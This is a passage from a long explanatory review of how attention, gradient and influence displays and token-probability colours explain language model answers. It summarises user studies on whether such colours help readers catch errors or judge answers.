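Together, the two mentions account for almost all of the probability, but each seems unimportant because removing only one lowers the probability by just 0.01 or 0.02. A better method also measures the effect of removing each mention when the other is already missing. Removing the first lowers the probability by 0.01 when the second is present and by 0.26 when it is missing, an average of 0.135. The average for the second mention is 0.145.

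A long prompt has too many combinations of pieces to try them all, so tools remove random sets of pieces and estimate the scores from the results. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used between 32 and 256 such removals for each passage they explained. Every removal requires another run of the model. The remaining text may also be unlike anything the model normally processes, so the model's output may not show how it used the original.

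Gradients take much less computation. A token enters the model as a list of numbers, and its gradient measures how fast the output's log probability would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. One run forwards and one backwards through the model gives the gradients for every token. A tool then has to turn each token's gradient into a single score. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a list of two is enough to show the common methods.

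| Token's numbers | Gradient | Length of the gradient | Gradient times numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 | 0.2, 0.1 | √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| −1, 1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 |

The length makes the two tokens look equally important, while the product gives the first a positive score and the second a small negative one. The product also includes the size of what the gradient multiplies. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a gradient alone leaves out that size, so it can have the same flaw as an attention weight.

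Both scores describe only how the model responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. A slight change to the numbers for "Australia" does not turn it into "France" or any other word, and the model may respond quite differently to a real replacement.

### Influence colours in Sequence Salience

In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) present a tool that displays gradient scores as coloured text. The user selects part of the model's answer, and the tool shades all the text before it, with darker colours for higher scores. Users can also enter an answer the model did not give. In the Australian example, they could ask which words favoured "Canberra" even though the model wrote "Sydney".

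The tool is for developers. In one of its case studies, a model recommending dishes from a menu tells a customer who can't eat eggs that a quiche Lorraine is "worth trying". When the developer selects this recommendation, the darkest lines include one from an earlier example in the prompt, which advised someone who dislikes onions to try the onion soup. The colours suggest where the problem might be, and the developer checks by correcting the example and running the test again.

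A map of influence scores can look sensible even if the model did not use the highlighted numbers correctly. In another case, a model gets a school mathematics problem wrong, and its influence scores are spread evenly over many numbers. After the developer removes some annotations from the prompt, the scores concentrate on the numbers that matter, but the model still gives a wrong answer.

Sequence Salience can combine token scores into words, sentences or paragraphs, which makes long prompts easier to read. It sums the scores in each segment, so a sentence of 40 tokens scoring 0.01 each totals 0.40 and looks darker than a single decisive word scoring 0.30. Large blocks of colour may also attract the eye. Tenney and colleagues did not find this a major problem in their examples, but they call that evidence anecdotal. They also warn that most methods of this type do not causally predict what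 a model will do, though they consider the scores a useful guide for people who can change the prompt and check the result.

### Teaching a display which heads matter

The best recent case for attention combines it with removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noticed that some attention heads are much more useful than others for explaining an answer. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrated on 27, 21 and 25, the distances that appeared in the answer. Two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

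Their method, AT2, learns one number, or coefficient, for each head. It then multiplies each head's attention weights by that head's coefficient and adds up the results:

score of a token = sum over all heads of (coefficient × attention weight on the token)

The three heads used earlier to compare averages and maximums show the difference this can make. Suppose the method learns coefficients of 0.2 for head A, 1 for head B and 0 for head C.

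| | The | capital | of | Australia | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Score with learned coefficients | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Head C, which used "The" as an attention sink, no longer affects the colours.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and removed random sets of tokens from each one 32 times, which required about 64,000 runs of the model. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how much each removal changed the probability of the answer. This only has to be done once for each model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recalculate the attention weights.

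AT2 was tested on new examples from Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. One test removed the five pieces of text with the highest scores and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random pieces. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and plain averages of attention, and about as well as methods that run many removals for every answer. Attention averages did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 worked almost as well with coefficients from a general set of examples as with coefficients from the same task.

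The researchers also tested the scores on questions that depend on two passages hidden among several irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. This improved its answers more than choosing passages by average attention did.

These results show that attention weights contain a lot of information about influence, but raw displays still use it poorly. AT2 works because it checks the weights against the effects of removing text, so it shares the limits of that method. It also ignores interactions between tokens, so it can't represent two clues that matter only in combination. And it doesn't fully solve the problem of "Sydney" and "Canberra". Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The model probably attends to text relevant to both, whichever word the software then picks.

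A lay reader could still mistake an influence map for a list of evidence. If a sentence in a source document is shaded dark, the answer would have been less likely without it. But the sentence may not support the answer, or the answer may be based on a misreading of it.

### Steps that are not in the text

Even a perfect influence map could colour only the words in the text, and some steps between a prompt and an answer correspond to none of those words. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes what happened inside Claude when it had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found internal features (patterns of activity they could link to a concept) for Dallas being in Texas and for the capital of Texas being Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

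"Texas" did not appear in the question. An influence map would probably darken "Dallas", "state" and "capital", and it might look the same for a model that had memorised "Austin" as the answer to this question. The map could correctly identify the important words without showing whether the model combined two facts or recalled one.

The same work found that Claude sometimes plans ahead. Asked to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude ended the line in "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. A reader who selects "rabbit" in an attention display sees the weights from just before the model wrote that word, when the plan had already shaped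 the rest of the line.

A display of attention weights also does not show why a head attended to a particular token. The weight depends on how well a query matches a key, but both are long lists of unlabelled numbers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Anthropic, 2025) addresses this by breaking a head's attention score into the effects of pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a head may attend to option B because earlier layers have marked it as the correct answer. An attention display would show a dark "B", but not the earlier computation that led the head to attend to it.

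## Do probability colours help readers catch errors?

Probability colours only need to direct readers to the words that need checking, which is easier than explaining why the model chose a word, as attention displays must. A helpful display reduces overreliance on the model without making readers reject correct answers.

### Two encouraging experiments

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early success with coloured words, helps people recognise machine-written text rather than find errors. It runs a text through a language model, such as a small version of GPT-2, and colours each word by its rank in the model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 are yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 are red, and all others are purple. Text generators of the time mostly picked likely words, so their output was almost entirely green and yellow, while human writing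 had more red and purple because people chose surprising words more often.

Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing judged whether texts were written by humans or machines, first five without the colours and then five with them. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The coloured texts always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain part of the gain. The students probably also knew more about language models than lay readers do. The result doesn't carry over to catching errors, because green in this tool means a word is predictable, not that it is true. In the made-up Australian example, "Sydney" was the model's second choice, so it would be green.

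In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked online workers to choose a car for a delivery business from each pair they were shown, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 workers used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5 that showed no probability colours. For one car in the last pair, the model tended to wrongly give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. About 93% of the search-engine users picked the right car from that pair, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

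The second experiment added colours and had 120 participants, again US-based online workers. They all used an AI search tool, this time based on the older GPT-3 because token probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. For a second group, the tool coloured only measurements, green if their generation probability was above 50% and red otherwise. A third group saw only the red colouring. For a number such as 47.2, the tool used only the probability of "47".

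The researchers staged the error by giving the model hidden instructions that contained the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third and final task. The first answer in that task therefore often contained a mistake, shown in red, and anyone who asked again would normally get the right figure.

| Display | Chose the right car in the final task | Average queries in that task | Reliability rating (out of 5) |
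|---|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 | 3.8 |

People without colours chose the right car much less often than the 50% expected from guessing, because the false figure made the wrong car look better. The colours roughly doubled accuracy, but more than four in ten people who saw them still chose the wrong car. The differences in the reliability ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

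Most of the improvement came from people asking follow-up questions. Among participants with colours whose first query covered the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question in the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. Without colours, 2 of 19 did so in each task. Accuracy in the two easy tasks was high in all three groups, so the colours did not noticeably discourage people from accepting right answers, although the red and green display slowed them down a little.

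### Little benefit for code, medicine or logic

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, studied 30 programmers at a large US technology company. The participants knew how to program, so they were not lay readers, but 16 had never used an AI coding tool. They had up to ten minutes each to fix three short, faulty programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. One program had no colours, one had colours on tokens with a low generation probability, and one had them on tokens that a programmer would probably edit.

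To predict the edits, the researchers had earlier given the same faulty programs to nine other programmers, six for each program, and they coloured every token that at least four of the six had changed. The result was therefore close to an answer key, and a real product would have to use a much less accurate prediction. The researchers set the cut-offs so that each of the two displays coloured just over 200 characters across the three programs.

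| | No colours | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of tests the repaired program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the colours (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The programmers were reliably faster when the colours marked likely edits than when they showed generation probability. They were also faster than with no colours, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance in a group of this size. Colouring by generation probability brought no clear benefit on any measure.

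Villavicencio and colleagues tested their red word colours with 192 online participants who were closer to lay readers, 48 for each of four displays. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding. None of the participants worked in medicine, but nearly all had a university degree, and the researchers required some familiarity with data analysis.

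People's final answers agreed with the AI 67.4% of the time with plain text and 73.0% with word colours, while accuracy was practically unchanged (65.7% and 64.8%). Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, but agreement with wrong answers also rose, from 51.7% to 57.3%, so if anything the colours increased overreliance. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the gain from accepting more right answers and the loss from accepting more wrong ones cancelled out.

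Of the other two displays, one was a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the other was a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. Neither changed agreement much, but both made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also reduced web searches from 34.2% of questions to 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues attribute the differences to how detailed the uncertainty information was. But the word colours came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used scores that the model generated as text when prompted. The heat map, bar and diagram also differed in format. The experiment therefore can't show that finer detail made people agree more.

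A larger experiment found that colours can reduce overreliance without improving people's judgment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 online workers to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to make two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, received advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. About a quarter of the participants saw the advice with strong red on tokens with a probability below 0.37 and pink on those from 0.37 up to 0.61.

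To find out whether people had become better at telling good advice from bad, Bo and colleagues calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice adopted ÷ share of unhelpful advice adopted

They left out cases where the first answer already matched the advice. Suppose people adopt 60% of the helpful advice and 40% of the unhelpful advice, a ratio of 1.5. If colours lower these figures to 45% and 30%, overreliance has fallen, but the ratio is still 1.5 because people have become more cautious about both kinds of advice.

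Something like this may have happened with the logic questions. The colours significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, and reliance on right advice appeared to fall too, though not significantly. The ratio rose, but the increase could be due to chance. In the jar task, the colours made people less willing to adopt a helpful estimate in full. Accuracy after advice did not differ significantly between the groups with and without colours in either task. Of the three interventions tested, only a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the advice improved the ratio, and only for the logic questions.

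### From labels to a list of things to check

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out doubtful words, sentences, passages and connections between statements, and lists them by priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong, such as a possible confusion between two places, and suggests how to check it, such as with a web search.

Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, checked long answers written by Qwen3-8B before passing them on to an imaginary teammate. They could check only five items in each answer. Each person used U-Lens for one answer and, for another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same scoring model, which estimates whether a statement is factually supported from signals produced during text generation.

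| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. Participants wasted far fewer checks with U-Lens, but the experiment did not establish that they became better at deciding whether a statement was true.

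Nobody checked an answer in plain text, so the results don't show whether sentence labels are better or worse than no labels. U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, and any of them could have saved the time. In interviews, participants particularly valued not having to decide where to begin. One said of ordinary warnings, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Eight of the 18 found the cards too wordy or repetitive.

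### Do the colours fall on the errors?

The experiments used different models, tasks and participants, so no single difference can explain all the results. The two most notable differences are whether the colours marked the actual errors and what readers could do about a coloured word.

| Experiment | Where the colours fell | How readers could check | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Usually on the staged error | Ask again and get the right figure | Rose from 26% to 53–58% |
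| Vasconcelos and colleagues, generation probability | Mostly on correct code | Run the program and its tests | No clear effect |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, likely edits | Mostly on errors | Run the program and its tests | Higher, but possibly by chance |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | On improbable words, with an unclear link to errors | Open links or search the web | None |
| Bo and colleagues | On improbable words, with an unclear link to errors | Think again or look again | No clear effect |

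The programming experiment is the best test of the first difference, because the programs and the amount of colour stayed almost the same while the signal behind the colours changed. One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every result. The display for likely edits coloured only that "0". The probability display instead coloured correct keywords, such as "class", "if", "else" and "return". It also missed the wrong function name in another program, but caught one real error in the third.

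Colour made programmers considerably more likely to change tokens that needed fixing, but hardly affected how often they changed other tokens. They edited or removed 64.7% of the tokens that the likely-edits display coloured, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens when these had no colour. For the tokens in the probability display, the figures were 26.1% with colour and 23.2% without.

GLTR's signal also suited its task. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the share of words in each of the four rank groups, and it separated human from machine text with an AUC of 0.87. Obeso and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.64 for token probability in long medical answers, so the students had much better information about their question than someone looking for medical errors in a probability display.

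The car experiment shows how people respond when an error is red, but it can't show how often errors would be red in ordinary use. If only half were red, and people treated the rest like plain text, accuracy on wrong answers would be about 42%, halfway between 58% (red errors) and 26% (plain text). It could be lower if seeing a false figure in green makes people more confident in it. Spatharioti and colleagues could not measure that effect because they had arranged for the error to be marked as low-confidence.

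### How many words have a colour?

Many participants complained about too much colour. In the medical experiment, some people called the word colours an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise". The adjustable threshold did not end these complaints. One programmer remembered highlights in every two or three lines and reported having "completely ignored" them.

Colouring only a few numbers explains less of the car experiment's success than it seems to. In that experiment, colouring every measurement worked about as well as colouring only the doubtful ones. The two programming displays coloured almost the same number of characters, yet people found one of them much more useful.

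People may like a lot of colour. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of showing a factuality score, an automatic estimate of how factual each part of an answer is. Some versions coloured everything on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the parts below a threshold, and some printed the scores as numbers. Each version was tested on single words and on phrases. Participants preferred the version that coloured every phrase. Because the researchers wrote the answers and scores by hand, the study shows which display people prefer, but not whether real scores would help them find errors.

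A more likely problem is that many coloured words will turn out to be fine, especially when the model is rarely wrong. In the medical and logic experiments, half the answers were wrong, far more than most people would see when asking a current model everyday questions. Suppose a display marks 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 50 out of 100 answers are wrong, it marks 35 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so marked answers are well worth checking. If only 5 are wrong, it marks three or four wrong answers and 19 right ones. Readers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

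### Does uncoloured text look safe?

A display that marks some words as doubtful may lead readers to assume that the rest are correct. Several programmers said they took a lack of colour as a sign that the code was correct. One explained, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

With the likely-edits display, programmers left 87.1% of the uncoloured tokens unchanged. When no token had a colour, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged. The difference doesn't show that they trusted uncoloured code more, because the second figure includes the faulty tokens, which people were always more likely to change, while the first excludes most of them.

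Deleting the extra "0" from the base 7 program was enough to pass all the tests the programmers had, but the program still mishandled one special case because a line was missing. Three of the nine people with the likely-edits display submitted it in that state, compared with three of ten with probability colours and two of eleven without colours. The colours therefore didn't obviously cause the oversight. The three with the likely-edits display finished sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, against 9.1 and 7.5 minutes for those who made the same mistake in the other two groups, but each average covers only two or three people.

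A colour display can mark only words that are in the answer. If an answer about a medicine is correct in every sentence but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug, the display cannot mark the omission.

The same worry came up with U-Lens, even though it gives people much more help. One participant said of errors in unmarked sentences that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another had not read the unmarked text very carefully. Six of the 18 participants worried that following the list broke up their reading or reduced their understanding of the whole answer. Some, however, spent extra time checking whether the tool had missed anything.

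False reassurance might also explain why word colours raised agreement in the medical experiment. Readers could assume that an answer with a few red words and many pale ones had been checked and mostly approved. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this, which would have required comparing wrong answers with many red words to equally difficult wrong answers with few.

Colours meant to support an answer can make it more convincing. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which the model highlights facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. These highlights do not represent probability. In a test, 63 university students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions. The highlights helped them recognise right answers but made them worse at spotting wrong ones. Green in a probability display could have a similar effect, since readers may take it as approval.

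### Can the reader check?

A reader who notices a doubtful word still has to find the right one. This was easy in the car experiment, because the tool had been supplied with the correct figure and people only had to ask again. Even so, about half of the people who had seen the colours and asked for a full comparison did not ask a meaningful follow-up question. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake with the same or greater confidence.

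Medical facts were harder to establish. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than guessing. People with word colours did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Those with the diagram searched less overall but more selectively, using the web for 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones.

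Bo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a search engine could not solve. Participants who saw a red word in a logical argument could only reconsider the argument, and most had already found the question too hard. On their own, they had answered 36.0% of questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. The simplest response to a warning was therefore to ignore the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad.

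The probability colours didn't help the programmers, even though they could easily check their code by running it and seeing which tests failed. Time was part of the difficulty, since 70% of them reached the ten-minute limit both with the colours and without them. Checking a coloured word that turned out to be correct took time they needed elsewhere.

The results fit the idea that probability colours help when they fall on the error and the reader has a quick, reliable way to check it. Among the experiments on errors, only the car experiment clearly met both conditions with probability colours. But this explanation rests mostly on comparisons between very different experiments. Only the programming experiment changed the signal while keeping the tasks the same, and none changed how easy it was to check while keeping the colours the same.

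### What do readers think the colours mean?

Even accurate colours can mislead people who misunderstand them. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them designs with confidence scores for a chatbot's answer. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already "double-checked" its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

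A word's generation probability means none of these things, since it also depends on how many other wordings were possible. Bo and colleagues reminded participants on every page that red meant "uncertain" and pink "slightly uncertain", but did not tell them that the colours came from word probabilities. A participant in the medical experiment complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined".

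Experts and lay readers may also want different levels of detail. Almost all the programmers rejected exact probabilities as distracting and hard to interpret, and preferred shading. Most of the eight people in Warren and colleagues' interviews preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low", especially for health questions, because numbers seemed more precise. But people understood the numbers very differently, so the numbers may have seemed more informative than they were.

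Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly, by far the largest group of lay readers in any of these studies. Participants saw one conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without a confidence label, a percentage or sources. These indicators applied to the whole answer, not to single words. They slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the display showed. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators help people catch errors.

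In the team's survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its health advice, which suggests that many people would welcome some kind of warning. But asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was among the most common. Many readers may therefore find a colour most useful if it comes with something to check it against, such as a source.

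Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, presents colouring improbable tokens as a way to show users how well an AI system works, and cites the car experiment. It says the technique could reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with the system's users. The medical experiment is a good reason to take this warning seriously. A realistic test would need to include errors in high-probability tokens, because the colours don't flag those.

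## Do attention and influence colours help readers judge an answer?

Attention and influence displays mostly colour the text before the answer. Unlike a dark word in a probability display, which may itself be wrong, a dark word in these displays is one the model drew on. Readers still have to work out whether the model's use of that word is a good or bad sign. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the display darkens "capital" and "Australia", the colours look reassuring although the answer is wrong. The colours could still help in other cases, for example by showing that the model relied on the wrong part of a document. But readers first have to interpret the shades as the designer intended.

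### Long words look more important

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people interpret such colours. The participants were 50 crowdworkers, lay people who do small paid tasks online. Each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, with colours that supposedly showed how a model had judged the reviewer's opinion. A darker red meant that a word was more important to the model. Participants rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so if people rated long words higher than short ones of the same shade, the length had to be responsible.

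The shade affected the ratings far more than anything else, so participants had understood the basic idea. But at the same shade, they rated words of about eight letters as more important than shorter ones, perhaps because the coloured area is larger. Ratings fell again for even longer words. Strongly positive or negative words and words in short sentences also got higher ratings. Ratings rose gradually during the experiment. People also judged the shades relative to each other, so a medium red seemed less important in a sentence that contained darker words.

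Some participants trusted their own judgement over the colours. One rated a red full stop 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they were unsure why it would matter. This scepticism could be right by accident in an attention display, since punctuation often has a high attention weight but contributes little. If the colours showed an accurate influence score, the same reader would be rejecting correct information about the model.

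Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts. The ratings were again affected by word length, sentence length and time, and participants saw words in capitals as more important. A third experiment, with 60 new participants, used real influence scores from a gradient method instead of random shades. Apart from the shade, word length was the only feature that affected the ratings in all three experiments.

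### The colour of the word next door

In a phrase such as "New York", the colour of "New" may change how important "York" seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested for such effects with the same rating task and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed ratings from 64 crowdworkers who saw random shades and 36 who saw real influence scores. The real scores came from SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

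With random shades, a neighbour could pull a word's rating towards its own shade or push it away. If "York" had a medium shade, a darker "New" made it seem more important, while a dark neighbour outside the phrase made it seem less important. With SHAP scores, neighbours still affected ratings, but in a different pattern. Words to the right in the same phrase now had an effect, pulling the ratings of pale words towards their own shade and pushing those of medium words away.

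These neighbour effects were small compared with the effect of the word's own shade. In the experiment with random shades, two of the three significant neighbour effects only just passed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Jacovi and colleagues describe their results as proof that such distortions exist in one realistic setting. The direction of the effect changed between their two experiments, so a designer could not use it to predict how a reader will see a particular word. The influence of word length is better established, as it also appeared in both of these experiments.

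### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in their third experiment. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars whose height showed the score. To correct the colours, the researchers used data from their first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and a program then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker in small steps. This removed all of the predicted distortion in "Horrible service." and 84% of it in "I remain unhappy."

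Correcting the colours worked less well with real readers. It stopped the ratings from drifting during the experiment, but word length now distorted them in a different way. Correction can also give two words with the same score different shades. The bars removed the effect of word length, since a long word gets no more ink than a short one. Most of the other distortions remained with both the corrected colours and the bars.

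Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should colour single words, but they did not test a remedy. A designer could give a whole phrase one colour, or score whole sentences, as Seo and colleagues do in SAVIS. No study has compared either approach with word colours by testing how lay readers perceive importance.

### The styles people prefer

Even if bars are easier to read correctly, people may not like them. Parra's *Analyzing the Design Space for Visualizing Neural Attention in Text Classification*, an interactive notebook that the university PUC Chile published online in 2019, is about ways to display attention. Another notebook, Observable's *formas encoding a palabras con peso en un texto*, contains code for five of them, which mark a word's weight with a circle, letter size, letter brightness, a horizontal bar or a coloured background.

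Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested three of these styles and plain text with five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial, with help from XLNet, a classifier (not a chatbot) that chose between five categories. The display used the attention weights from XLNet's last layer, averaged over the attention heads. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful they had found the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability.

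In the reported comparisons by type of article, the highlights averaged between 2.03 and 2.58 with a coloured background or varying brightness, and between 1.57 and 1.75 with bars. The predicted probability averaged more than 4 for every type of article, whichever style the experts saw. This was one number for the whole decision, from a model that was nearly always right, so its success is weak evidence of how well the probabilities of single words in a chatbot's answer would do.

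The experts also filled in a standard questionnaire about their workload. Higher numbers mean more of each quality.

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Feeling of having done well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Coloured background | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Brightness | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

A coloured background seemed to make the work less demanding than plain text, but the experts felt slightly more frustrated and less successful with it. There were only five experts and their answers varied widely, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The study measured only what the experts thought of the highlights, not whether they sorted the articles more accurately with them.

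The low ratings for highlights may partly be due to how this map was made. It used only the last layer and averaged the attention heads, and both choices can hide important links. The experts may also have had little use for any highlights, since they could recognise a randomised trial from the abstract themselves. A lay reader might need more help, but would also find it harder to notice when the wrong words were highlighted.

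The dislike of bars is more surprising, because guides to chart design usually rank length above colour. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* points out that these rankings are largely based on how accurately people can read a value from a complete chart. It also tests other qualities, including whether a mark stands out from its surroundings. Someone skimming an abstract may care more about which words stand out than about whether a weight is 0.4 or 0.5. The type of bar may matter too. Carvallo and colleagues drew horizontal bars under the words, while Schuff and colleagues drew bars in a separate area with a fixed top and bottom. People's dislike of the first kind therefore doesn't show whether they would dislike the second, which removed the distortion.

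Coloured text did much worse in an informal study by Dong, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks*. They asked 61 students from different subjects to rate four displays of an older question-answering model from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The model matched the words of a question to those of a paragraph.

| Display | Readability | Overview without clutter | Reflecting the model's judgment |
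|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured text | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Grid of coloured squares | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Lines between words | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Lines combined with a compact row of colours | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The combined display was the researchers' own design, and participants rated it highest on all three questions, though its lead over plain lines on the last question could be due to chance. Coloured text probably scored lower because it does not show which word in the question belongs to which word in the paragraph. The experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study read only one text, so they did not need those links. Letting the reader select a token avoids much of the problem, because the display then shows only that token's links.

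The ratings in the last column are hard to interpret because students who have seen only a picture of a model's attention cannot know how the model evaluated the text. The ratings show how plausible the display seemed, and students could have rated a misleading map just as highly.

### Putting the colours into words

A display could also use a sentence or two to describe the important words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared such descriptions with coloured text. The ten participants were not lay readers, as all had a background in computational linguistics, though they had little or no experience with explanation methods. They had to guess which category a BERT model had chosen for each film review or news article they saw.

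One kind of description used fixed phrases to name the words with the highest influence scores. For another, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the text with a score after each word and asked it to explain the model's choice. The table compares both with an ordinary heat map. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how easy it was to understand.

| Explanation | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, news | Ease, film reviews | Ease, news |
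|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.8% | 79.8% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Fixed phrases | 87.5% | 79.5% | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5's description | 94.1% | 77.6% | 5.9 | 5.8 |

People found GPT-3.5's descriptions the easiest to understand for both film reviews and news, and also the most helpful. The descriptions helped them guess the model's choice better for film reviews. For news, however, people made the fewest correct guesses with these descriptions, though the difference was small.

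The descriptions were also less faithful than the heat maps they were based on. In one case, GPT-3.5 named "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores. In another, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Its descriptions sometimes questioned BERT's decision, which shows that they reflected its own interpretation of the text as well as the scores. GPT-3.5 also had access to the category BERT had chosen. The researchers deleted the category's name and close synonyms from the descriptions, but the remaining words may still have revealed it.

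Participants found it harder to guess BERT's answer when it was wrong. For film reviews, correct guesses with the heat map fell to 74.5%, probably because participants expected BERT's answer to match their own reading. People can often guess from the text alone that a good model will label an angry review negative. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many guesses the colours improved.

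### Letting users decide what to colour

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that explains answers from language models. Users group the words before the tool scores them by removing some at random. Grouping lets users keep together phrases such as "made it worth it", whose meaning is spread over several words.

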